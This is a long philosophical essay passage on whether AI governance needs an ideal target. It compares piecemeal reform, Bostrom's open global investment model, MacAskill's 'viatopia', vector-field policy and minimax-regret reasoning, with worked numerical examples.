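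Some critics reply that a comparison always contains an ideal, even if the person making it doesn't admit this. Dowding argues in *What is the Idea of Justice?* that public deliberation can promote justice only if people follow the Enlightenment's principles of reason, and that these are universal features of the theories Sen criticises. He may be right that Sen needs these principles, but people can follow them without having a description of a perfectly just society.

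Someone who thinks that less torture is always better is committed to an ideal of no torture. But that ideal follows from the criterion and adds nothing to it, so we don't need to imagine a world without torture to see that ten cases are better than twenty.

A better reason to want an ideal is that people sometimes need to know when to stop. Valentini argues that if justice has a point beyond which no improvement is possible, we have an interest in knowing where it is, because once we reach it we should preserve what we have. Regulators face a more modest version of this question when they ask whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Showing that the model is safer than the last one isn't enough to answer it. But they could answer it by comparing what would happen if the company released the model with what would happen if it waited, which doesn't require an account of perfect safety.

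Ranking options requires criteria, but it doesn't require that one option be the best. People who compare options can still look for an optimum among them. *Sen's Modest Justice* (2014) points out that a theorist could look for the best possible arrangements for selfish, undisciplined and manipulative people. It argues that theories of the perfectly just society are so remote from real politics because they assume everyone complies with justice, not because they search for the best.

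### Reform without a blueprint

Karl Popper defended a practical version of this view in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the utopian engineer, who decides on the ideal state first and then redesigns society to reach it, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the most urgent evils and tries to remove them. Popper thought that people agree more readily about evils such as hunger than about the ideal society. He also argued that the results of reforming one institution, such as unemployment insurance, are fairly easy to judge, whereas if everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. And a government carrying out a complete redesign needs so much power that people may be afraid to tell it what has gone wrong.

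Popper allowed that a piecemeal engineer might have an ideal in mind and hope that humanity would reach it one day. He objected to treating that ideal as a blueprint for which the present generation has to make sacrifices.

Popper's argument depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. With AI they may not always be able to, and MacAskill, among others, rejects piecemeal reform as a guide to the world after superintelligence. If a government allows a company to deploy a system that nobody can switch off, the government will not get another try. Popper's reasoning still gives a government a strong reason to avoid steps it can't reverse. But it is less useful when every option, including delay, is irreversible. A country that waits may let another gain a permanent lead.

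In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how officials actually decide, through a method he called successive limited comparisons. They consider only a few policies, most of them slightly different from the present one, and compare them where they differ. Suppose two policies would serve five of an official's goals equally well, but one would serve a sixth goal slightly better and the other a seventh. The official only has to decide which of those two gains matters more. She doesn't need to rank all her values in general, and Lindblom doubted that anyone could.

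An official choosing between two inspection regimes for AI companies might be able to compare them without a general theory of the value of security. If one regime would detect a few more security failures and the other would protect trade secrets slightly better, she can ask whether the extra detection is worth the added risk to trade secrets.

Lindblom also thought that people could agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In the United States, liberals supported an extension of old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it hoping to reduce unions' demands for private pensions. Lindblom considered such agreement the practical test of a good policy. The test is weak when the people who will suffer most from the policy, such as future generations, have no part in the agreement.

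He admitted that officials who use his method may overlook excellent policies simply because past policies do not suggest them. By improving things step by step, they may also get stuck at a local peak, a danger that Gerald Gaus studied in detail. But officials can compare a wider range of policies, including ones that would make large changes.

In *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory* (2012), David Wiens argues that institutional designers should start with failures, find out what caused them, and design institutions that prevent them. Suppose an AI company releases a dangerous model although its own testers had warned against it. Investigators might find that the testers reported to a manager whose bonus depended on the release date. The company could have them report to someone else, and it could understand why this would help without a theory of the perfect AI company.

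A diagnosis of this kind still requires a judgement that something went wrong and evidence about the causes. That evidence is easier to get after an accident, which is a serious limitation when even one accident would be unacceptable, although near misses and failures in other industries can supply some of it.

### Comparing actions instead of societies

Sen compares states of affairs, such as a country with and without universal medical insurance. Bagg, in *Realism Against Legitimacy*, thinks political theorists should compare the actions open to particular people and organisations. Theorists should start with an actor, such as a campaign group, a party or a state, and set out its main choices and constraints. They should then predict the probable results of each choice and judge which looks best, given everything that matters in the situation.

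Bagg's main reason is uncertainty. Someone who works backwards from an ideal can give wrong advice by misjudging either whether the distant society would be good or which path leads there. Working forwards is also uncertain, but people usually know more about the near future than about the distant future, and Bagg wants them to rely most on what they know best. They develop general rules later, when they notice that certain choices recur. For example, a community leader who has dealt with several cases of police violence might draw up a decision tree for the next one.

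Comparing available options is useful in AI policy, where people often discuss whether "we" should slow down even though no single actor can make that choice. Anthropic can delay its next training run, a legislature can pay for inspectors, and an engineer can refuse to work on a project. Comparing a world with a treaty to a world without one doesn't help any of them decide what to do, because none of them can bring about the treaty alone.

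The method starts from present circumstances, but it need not favour moderate policies. Bagg criticises writers who urge everyone to compromise for the sake of democratic stability, because they mostly consider the choices of political leaders and forget those of activists. His example is Frederick Douglass, who called for confrontation with American slaveholders who would not listen to argument. Confrontation may have been the realistic option in that situation. Similarly, campaigners against superintelligence might conclude that demanding a complete ban is their best option, even if they expect to get less.

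Bagg's advice about uncertainty is harder to accept when the worst outcomes are also the least certain. Suppose that releasing a model would bring a well-understood benefit of 10 units, along with a small chance of a permanent disaster that would do 2,000 units of harm. If experts put that chance anywhere between 0.1 and 3 per cent, the expected loss is between 2 and 60 units. Whether the company should release the model therefore depends on the risk, which it understands less well than the benefit. If it gave the disaster less weight because the estimates are speculative, it would be favouring release without having learned anything more about the risk. A description of an ideal society would not help either, because the company needs a better estimate of the risk.

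### Two proposals for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world the way electricity did, over decades, as people and institutions learn to use it. They also expect people to remain in control. They acknowledge that others predict an uncontrollable superintelligence, and that a defence against one of these futures could make the other more dangerous. They don't think officials can resolve the disagreement by calculating expected benefits, because nobody has reliable probabilities.

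Narayanan and Kapoor instead rank policies by resilience, meaning how well a society could cope with harms it did not foresee. They favour measures such as reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few organisations, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

This ranking requires a modest benchmark but no ideal society. To say that a society has recovered from a shock, we have to say what it has recovered, and Narayanan and Kapoor clearly want that to include democratic institutions and human control. Someone who thinks present institutions are deeply unjust might value resilience less, because it could preserve what they want to replace.

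The forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* matters more than its benchmark. Resilience is valuable if people can notice harms and respond to them. If an AI system could take control quickly and permanently, people could not recover, and confining such systems to a few organisations might be worth the concentration of power. Someone who disagrees with the paper for this reason is disputing P(o | a), the probability of each outcome under each policy, rather than the absence of a target.

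In the working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) compares ways of organising the development of AGI. He proposes that one or more companies should develop it under government regulation, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. The host government would promise not to seize the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo. He says he is offering it for comparison with other options and is not very confident that it is right.

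Bostrom doesn't claim that the model is fair, since people in poor countries could buy few shares and would have little influence. But he asks "compared to what?", because they would probably have even less influence over a secret American government project. A United Nations project might include more people, but he thinks that powerful governments and investors would have little reason to support it and that it could take a long time to set up. He therefore ranks the options by criteria such as how widely they spread benefits and influence, whether powerful actors would have reason to support them, and whether anyone could put them into practice soon enough.

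Bostrom compares open investment with a nationalised American project partly by their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. For the nationalised project he assumes, generously, that all Americans would have equal stakes. If a fraction p of the world's people have equal stakes and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so the project's coefficient is roughly 0.96. By this measure, open investment is more equal.

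The result reverses if we measure equality by how much the top 1 per cent holds. Bostrom notes that the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. If they owned a similar share of the AGI company, nationalisation would be more equal by this measure, because no group containing 1 per cent of humanity could hold more than 1/4.2 of the stakes in the nationalised project, or about 24 per cent. The ideal under both measures is an equal share for everyone, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. People who agree on that ideal would still need to decide whether it is worse to exclude most of the world or to let a small group hold so much.

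Supporters of a rival model use criteria differently. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends an international project based on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. According to the paper, most of the benefit comes from the project having a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The task is then to find the most politically feasible option that meets both conditions. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several, but having several independent companies would fail Forethought's first condition.

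Bostrom writes about an "ideal form" of open global investment, and suggests that people who favour the model should move closer to that form and resist changes, such as nationalisation, that lead away from it. This makes the model a kind of target, although a closer approximation is not always a better one. The target covers how to develop AGI and doesn't describe the society that should exist afterwards.

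An assumption about the end state is easier to find in Bostrom's choice of options. The alternatives he names at the start are modelled on the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN and Intelsat, and each is a way of building AGI. Someone who would prefer that humanity never built AGI, or waited fifty years, would want to include a moratorium. Bostrom could add one without changing his method, but he would then have to compare futures with AGI to futures without it.

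## The case for aiming at an intermediate state

Bostrom's target covers how companies develop AGI, while William MacAskill wants a target for the society that exists after superintelligence. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses the term "viatopia" for an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. He compares aiming for viatopia to the choice of a teenager who has little idea what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He also compares it to lost travellers climbing to where they can see the land.

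MacAskill defines "viatopia" more exactly in a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the forum version of the essay. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge today.

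This definition includes some odd cases. If extinction has a value of zero, a society with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a best feasible outcome would just qualify. So would a society certain to remain half as good as it could be. Few people would call either "on track". For people who don't think value can be measured in numbers, MacAskill offers an alternative definition that requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. That version excludes both cases and is closer to what he seems to mean.

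### Objections to utopias and to piecemeal reform

MacAskill objects to utopias mainly because of their record. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have described perfect societies that now look dystopian, and each generation has confidently made mistakes that its descendants found obvious. He thinks this record is bad even without counting the atrocities people have committed for utopian ideals. He expects that any utopia people designed today would look abhorrent to wiser descendants.

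Some parts of the old utopias have aged well. Many readers now admire Plato's proposal that women be able to rule alongside men, though few admire his plans to censor poets and raise the rulers' children in common. His contemporaries had no easy way to tell which proposals would last. The record of these utopias is therefore stronger evidence against complete plans than against the kind of outline that Rawls asked for.

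MacAskill argues that piecemeal reform, which Popper defended, can't set priorities when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, developers could speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow down and invest in security and wisdom. A reformer who deals with whatever is visibly wrong might choose speed, because disease is killing people now. In a 2026 interview on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin objected that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate, and that piecemeal reformers have no way to say that one problem is much more important than another.

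People can do more by comparing options than this suggests. About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. Someone who cares only about people alive today could favour delaying advanced AI by a year if that reduced the risk by this much, unless earlier cures would save more people. They could decide by estimating both effects, without choosing a target outcome.

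She would have more trouble with a danger that kills nobody, such as a comfortable world settling permanently into arrangements far worse than it could have had. Its people might suffer no obvious evil that a reformer could remove. MacAskill's complaint applies much better to this danger than to extinction.

### What any society would want

Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill extends the idea to societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His provisional list contains material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to coordinate and so avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk.

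He adds conditions that would help a society steer towards the best futures. Such a society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. Its ways of making decisions should help people achieve what they value, and its institutions should be hard to overturn.

David Mathers, a reader of the forum version, noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he strongly favours distributing power widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and that people with total power stop hearing the disagreement that might correct them.

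The interview is his fullest later account of the idea. He had promised more essays on what a viatopia would be like, but his Forethought author page, *William MacAskill*, listed none with that word in the title between January and late April 2026. In the interview he cares more about the questions than about his present answers. The questions people need to settle are how widely to distribute power, whether AI systems and future generations should have any of it, when to make the biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting, markets or some other method.

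Wiblin suggested a constitutional convention as an analogy, and MacAskill agreed. As MacAskill remembers it, about 40 people debated for three months to design the United States, and they agreed on procedures that later generations could use to change the country. They could instead have put one family in power permanently. Either choice would have locked something in, but the procedures left much more room for experiment.

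### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted the long reflection, a period in which people live in a stable world, safe from catastrophe, and work out what the best society would be. Convergence Analysis later used this idea in its test for endgames. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which suggests that such a period might be justified before an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one of several possible viatopias.

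The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known critic of the long reflection. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) calls it "spectacularly bad" and lists the durations its supporters have suggested, which range from centuries to perhaps a million years.

A wait that long would need an authority able to stop every group from leaving early for other stars, because even one could claim resources while everyone else was still deciding how to use them. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the authority's risk of collapse could be no more than about 1 in 14,000 each year. If it did last, the people running it might not want the reflection to end.

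In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant argues that Hanson simply has different values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by software copies of human minds. The participant says that this economy would contain very little of what people now value, and that Hanson does not find it undesirable. That may explain his hostility to the long reflection, but it doesn't answer the worry about enforcement, which someone with MacAskill's values could share.

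MacAskill no longer thinks the reflection has to be long. Superintelligent AI might do so much of the thinking that people could finish quickly, so he doesn't want to define viatopia as requiring a long reflection. A short one would need much less enforcement, but people would depend on AI for most of the reasoning and have less time to discover if it had gone wrong.

### How much survival leaves out

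MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (August 2025) distinguishes making the future better from preventing catastrophes such as extinction. According to Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), MacAskill opens by claiming that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as making sure it survives.

Let S be the probability that humanity survives, and let F be the average value of the futures in which it does, as a fraction of the best feasible future. If extinction has a value of zero, the expected value of the future is S × F. Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.2. The expected value is then 0.16. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 0.2, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8. These figures don't account for how hard either task would be, and F might be almost impossible to change.

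F could be low even in a peaceful and prosperous world. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse use "no easy eutopia" for the view that, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to bring about the best future, only a narrow range of likely futures has most of the achievable value. In the interview, Wiblin gives a reason for this view that he and MacAskill share. The best future would contain a great deal of whatever is best, as well as lacking bad things, and whatever is best may be much better than things that closely resemble it.

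Suppose a civilisation has to answer ten separate questions, such as whether AI systems can suffer, how many people there should be, and who may own resources in space. Each wrong answer halves the value of the future. A civilisation that gets eight answers right has done well by most standards, but it loses three quarters of the value. If people have a 70 per cent chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, they have less than a 3 per cent chance of getting all ten right. Anyone who fixes a detailed target now will therefore almost certainly include at least one mistake, and so lose at least half the value of the future.

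MacAskill's own work in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes and kinds, shows how easily this could happen. He says that the well-specified theories all imply that, with fixed resources, the best future consists of one very good life copied over and over. On his new "saturation view", each further copy adds less value than the last, so the best future contains a great variety of lives. If he is right, a civilisation that had planned its future around one of the older theories would have filled the universe with near-duplicates.

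The argument depends on how much each mistake reduces the value of the future. If each reduced it by only 2 per cent, ten mistakes would still leave more than 80 per cent of the value. MacAskill accepts that viatopia would then be much less interesting. If people could get nearly all of the value by ending poverty, illness and dictatorship, they would probably do so anyway. Those who believe this can aim directly at a world without these evils.

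A narrow target might still be within reach. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because engineers could see whether their machines flew, whereas a civilisation that had badly misjudged what makes life valuable might not notice its mistake.

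### Judging progress without a destination

Mathers also raised a more basic objection, asking why, if people are bad at describing utopia, they would be any better at describing viatopia. A year earlier, MacAskill had told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

People can compare some policies without knowing which final outcome to aim for. Suppose a policy raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent, and let F be the expected value of the future if humanity survives. The policy then raises the expected value of the future from 0.8F to 0.9F, an increase of one eighth. That proportion is the same whether F is large or small, as long as F is positive and the policy doesn't change it.

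This supports the claim that one society is better placed than another, but it doesn't show that either is on track. To know whether a society has reached half the value of a best feasible outcome, someone would have to estimate F, which requires a view about what the best outcome would be. MacAskill's list may still be useful for ranking societies, even though nobody can apply his definition to them.

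It is harder to tell whether people are reflecting well than whether they are safe. Wei Dai, who has also written about the long reflection, wrote in a comment on the essay that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability and philosophical training to reflect well, and that AI could easily make this worse. He thinks a solution probably requires an account of how to reason about values that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

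Suppose that, after ten years of talking to AI advisers, most of humanity came to agree about ethics. The better arguments might have won, or the advisers might have been persuasive and flattering. We couldn't tell which from the agreement alone. We could look for warning signs, such as critics being unable to reach an audience, or advisers leading people with different starting views to the conclusion preferred by the company that makes them. But a society with none of these signs could still be wrong about ethics.

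MacAskill's hopes don't depend on everyone agreeing. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider whether groups with different values could get most of what they want by trading. Some people might care mainly about protecting life on Earth, while utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the first group looked after Earth and the utilitarians settled other star systems, MacAskill thinks each might get 99.99 per cent of what it wanted.

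Trade works much less well between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. If two groups of utilitarians each control half the universe and see no value in the other's idea of happiness, then without a deal each achieves half of what it could have achieved with the whole universe. They would both gain from creating a hybrid kind of life everywhere only if each thought it more than half as good as its own ideal, and MacAskill guesses that such hybrids are rare. His biggest worry is extortion. If people will give up resources to prevent cruelty, someone might threaten cruelty to get those resources.

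### Open futures and stable rules

A viatopia should keep many futures possible but also prevent anyone from easily overturning its institutions. These aims can conflict, because a rule that nobody can change excludes every future without that rule.

Some rules close off much less than others. A ban on engineered viruses that could kill everyone removes a few futures and protects almost all the rest, while a permanent ban on settling space would remove a large share. A society could therefore make a rule hard to change only when breaking it would be irreversible, and leave other rules to ordinary politics. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* makes a related proposal that any new global governance arrangements should be explicitly temporary. That would help with most institutions, but letting the ban on lethal viruses expire could be dangerous.

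The people who write such rules also decide what counts as an open future. MacAskill faced a similar complaint about his earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) notes that most of the book's examples of lasting value lock-in came from conquest, and concludes that locking in values is a project to avoid. It also objects that MacAskill and his movement claim the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. A viatopia would partly answer the first objection, because it would lock in procedures more than particular values. The second still applies, since procedures also need the consent of the people who will live under them.

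### The values in the list

Societal primary goods are supposed to be useful whatever future people want. Low catastrophic risk comes close to meeting that standard. But a religious community that values simplicity may not want material abundance or more powerful technology, and may think that too much of either would destroy its way of life. MacAskill acknowledges that some believers would find it abhorrent even to consider giving up their faith, so a society that encourages everyone to reconsider their values is not neutral toward them.

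The list favours societies that are rich, inventive, tolerant and willing to change their minds. Many people would defend those values, and they rule out much less than a detailed utopia would. But a critic could reasonably ask MacAskill to argue for them as values instead of presenting them as useful to everyone. Ramsahoye even describes MacAskill's research programme as part of a "utopian turn" in effective altruism, the movement MacAskill helped to found.

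One of MacAskill's examples shows how an intermediate state can become a final one. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" is a world of separate communities that people are free to leave. MacAskill thinks this could be a viatopia, because the best communities might win out over time as people chose between them. Someone who values freedom of choice for its own sake might want to keep the arrangement forever. People with these two views could support the same institutions today but disagree about whether humanity should ever move on from them.

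A reader of Forethought's newsletter went further and suggested viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that never gives a final answer to how to live. Such a society would avoid committing to a grand vision that turned out to be a mistake. But permanent openness would then be the end state, and if one future were best, the society might refuse to settle on it.

### Leaving the future to markets

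MacAskill warns that, without a positive vision, humanity will get whatever markets and geopolitics produce. One forum reader, Simon, replied that markets might be the best viatopia available. Under Simon's proposal, governments would stop any company from monopolising superintelligence and would tax externalities, the harms people cause to others without paying for them. Nobody would need to describe the best future, because it would emerge from what people chose to buy and sell. Simon initially argued that markets without monopolies or untaxed externalities would maximise social welfare.

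Ord answered that the theorems behind this claim do not support it. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, competitive markets without failures reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Such an outcome can leave one person with almost everything and 8 billion in misery. By the second theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Ord pointed out that a good outcome may then be due mostly to the redistribution.

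Simon agreed that redistribution matters and suggested that taxes and transfers might be enough, since governments already have institutions for both. He may be right that this is a better place to start than inventing new institutions. But governments would have to choose among the many efficient outcomes, and the theorems don't rank them.

Taxes on externalities raise the same difficulty. Suppose training an AI system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. That is 800,000 expected deaths, and if a government valued each life at $10 million, the tax would be $8 trillion. No company could pay it, so the tax would work as a ban. If the government also counted the people who would never be born, the tax would be far higher, and economists couldn't calculate it without taking a position on what those lives are worth.

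Markets also provide too little of what MacAskill and his colleagues call moral public goods. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026) gives the example of ending poverty, which people may care about a little but not enough to pay for individually. If each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on the poor at one cent, that dollar produces ten dollars of value for the group, but none of them has enough reason to spend it. A government could correct this with taxes, provided it knew how much people cared and they agreed to pay.

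### Getting to the intermediate state

A viatopia needs the ability to coordinate, and creating one would also take a great deal of coordination. If companies and governments could already agree to slow AI and share power, they would have much of what MacAskill wants. One reader of the newsletter complained that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would have had it already. Another asked how AI companies and the public could reach agreement before someone made irreversible changes.

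Some of MacAskill's readers have looked for ways to reach the intermediate state. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) maps the groups whose support it would require. Charbel-Raphael proposes principles that every organisation building superintelligence should sign, including a commitment to prevent dangerous concentrations of power. He admits that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design, but thinks the United Nations Charter shows that countries can align without becoming uniform.

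People who want a viatopia may still disagree about how to reach it. MacAskill says that many people who worry about extinction would concentrate power during the dangerous period, because every additional actor with powerful AI is another possible source of catastrophe. If each of ten actors had an independent 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity, the total risk would be about 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single actor. But ten actors would still give the higher expected value if the futures in which humanity survived were, on average, more than about a fifth better under shared power. MacAskill's preference for shared power therefore depends on his belief that one ruler would probably miss the best futures.

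The order in which a society acquires the goods on his list also matters. If technological capability arrives well before the ability to coordinate, it may raise the risk of catastrophe and make the rest of the list harder to achieve. Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, in which a coalition of democracies would build superintelligence together, is meant to address this problem. Wiblin reports that MacAskill thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to do so together. He considers the project safer than one run by the United States alone, though not necessarily ideal. The project would itself be a step toward the intermediate state, and governments would have to agree to it while they were still rivals.

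Tristan Katz, another reader of the forum version, thinks the priority should be to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe. He wants any positive vision of the transition to carry a warning that people should be trying to avoid that future. MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include slowing the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Katz and MacAskill could therefore vote for the same slowdown next year.

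## The case for policies that suit many end states

Some writers think governments should look from the start for policies that people who want different futures, such as Katz and MacAskill, can all support. These policies would be robust, meaning that they do acceptably well under many views of the right end state and many forecasts. A government could then act before anyone had settled on a final or intermediate target.

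### Moving from any starting point

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume that superintelligence may arrive this century and ask how that should change people's priorities. They look for changes that people with many different moral and political theories would each have reason to make, without defending any one theory, and call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move.

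Let X be the emphasis someone thinks governments should now give to economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. In those circumstances, the person should want governments to give equality an emphasis of f_Y(X). A socialist and a libertarian start with very different values of X, but if f_Y adds something to both, each should care more about equality than before, without accepting the other's theory. The function can also be more complicated, because some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others matter more.

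The method works only if f has some pattern. If superintelligence gave each ideology its own unrelated reasons to change, f would be just a lookup table, and people would have to go back to arguing about which ideology is right. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to harm the other, but neither would want both of them to attack more.

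Bostrom and colleagues sort the qualities they want in a policy into four groups. The efficiency group covers how much there is to share and how much people waste or destroy. Superintelligence might help someone invent a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to kill everyone, so it matters more than usual that somebody can stop a catastrophe when ordinary cooperation fails. They call this "conditional stabilization" because they want drastic measures, such as intensive global surveillance, only if a catastrophe would otherwise happen.

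As an example of allocation, the category that covers who gets what, they use a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone. For 7.6 billion people this would cost $304 trillion, almost four times what the world economy produced in 2017. If superintelligence expanded the economy to about $6 quadrillion, the same income would take 5 per cent of it. Someone who cares only a little about poverty could therefore oppose the scheme today but support it after that growth.

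The population group concerns the creation of new beings, especially digital minds. If some digital minds could vote, one could copy itself a million times before an election. A democracy would then have to deny the vote to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let the rich buy influence by paying for copies. So people who support democracy, for whatever reason, should want more control over who creates new voters than they do today.

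The process group is about how decisions get made. Events might move faster than governments can negotiate treaties, which is a reason to want institutions that can act quickly. Bostrom and colleagues add that being able to slow AI down enough for ordinary decision-making to keep up would work just as well.

The argument about income is the most convincing of these, since it works for almost anyone who cares about poverty. The argument about pace gives less guidance, because a government could respond by acting faster or by slowing AI down. The full list also favors some end states over others. It includes policies that very probably lead to safe superintelligence eventually, which a supporter of a permanent limit would reject.

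### Robust decision making

Research on planning offers another way to look for robust policies. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes deep uncertainty as a situation where the people involved don't know, or don't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. RAND analysts use a method called robust decision making for such problems, which include water supply and coastal flooding. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) explains that the method uses computers to test strategies against a great many possible futures, without trying to predict which one will happen.

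*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this method with an early study of climate policy. The analysts used a model of how people choose energy technologies to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They didn't know the true values of many numbers in the model, so they selected 1,611 plausible combinations. In each resulting future, they measured how far each policy fell short of the best policy for that future. They could then identify when adding a subsidy to the tax was worthwhile, such as when people could learn about a technology by adopting it. The last step of the method is to search for futures in which the favoured policy fails, and to use those failures to design a better one.

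Economists have observed for decades how people respond to energy prices, but analysts who applied this method to superintelligence would have no similar record to build a model from. A simulation of thousands of futures would mostly vary the analysts' own guesses, though it might still reveal a policy that fails under nearly all of them.

### Choosing by the largest regret

The amount by which a policy falls short of the best available one is its regret. If s(a, v) is the score of policy a under view v, its regret is

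R(a, v) = max_b s(b, v) − s(a, v)

where b ranges over all the available policies. The minimax regret rule is to find each policy's largest regret and choose the policy for which that number is smallest. Economists have applied the rule to climate policy when they were unsure both which climate model was correct and how heavily to discount the future. The discount rate is partly an ethical question, so there is some precedent for using the rule when people disagree about values.

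Suppose a government is considering three AI policies: speed up, slow down, or build the capacity to verify what developers are doing and then decide. These invented scores show how good each policy looks to people with three different end states in mind:

| End state | A: speed up | B: slow down | C: verify, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit on superintelligence | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Long reflection | 40 | 80 | 70 |
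| Rapid abundance | 90 | 30 | 65 |
| **Largest regret** | **60** | **60** | **25** |

Speeding up is 60 points worse than slowing down for someone who wants a permanent limit, and 60 points better for someone who wants rapid abundance. C is at most 25 points below the best policy under each of the three views, so the rule selects it even though it is never the best.

The government can make this choice without deciding which future to aim for, and this counts against Necessity. It still needs descriptions of several end states and forecasts of what each policy would do, because the scores depend on both.

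C might also appeal to one person who is unsure which view is right. B scores 10 points more than C under a permanent limit and under a long reflection, but 35 points less under rapid abundance. B therefore has a higher expected score than C only if her confidence in rapid abundance is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent. If she divides the rest of her confidence equally between the other two views, A has the highest expected score above about 62 per cent, and C has the highest between those two figures.

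Someone certain that humanity needs a permanent limit has no such reason to choose C. She might accept it as a compromise with people who want rapid abundance, but that depends on what she expects to happen without an agreement. She can't work that out from the regret table, because it doesn't include anyone's bargaining power.

Much of C's advantage also comes from hedging, which doesn't require any verification. A government that tossed a fair coin between speeding up and slowing down would have a maximum expected regret of 30, only five points more than C's. To be clearly better than a coin toss, C has to lead to a better decision, which requires inspectors to learn something useful and officials to act on it.

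Some real proposals resemble C. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the institutions they would need to regulate AI and decide later how much to use them. Regulating too early might stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, but institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may be too late. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keeping its long-term options open. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to restrict the pace of progress towards it.

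Winter and Bullock say that optimists and pessimists should agree on building this capacity. But they assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and they want measures with a negligible effect on innovation. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would want to slow it much more. She might find their proposal too similar to speeding up AI development, because companies would continue their work while the government hired inspectors.

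### Which views count

If the government in the example dismissed rapid abundance as reckless, the rule would select B, the best policy under both remaining views. If it considered only rapid abundance, the rule would select A. The government has to decide whose views to consider before applying the rule, and people who object to the result will probably object to that decision.

If the government admits every view, a small group with an extreme one can change the result as easily as a majority can. Suppose a fourth group regards government inspection of computers as tyranny and scores policies A, B and C at 70, 50 and 0. C's largest regret rises to 70, which makes it the worst of the three under the rule, while A and B remain tied at 60. The government could exclude the group as unreasonable, but it would have to argue about values to justify that, and the method was meant to reduce the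 need for such arguments.

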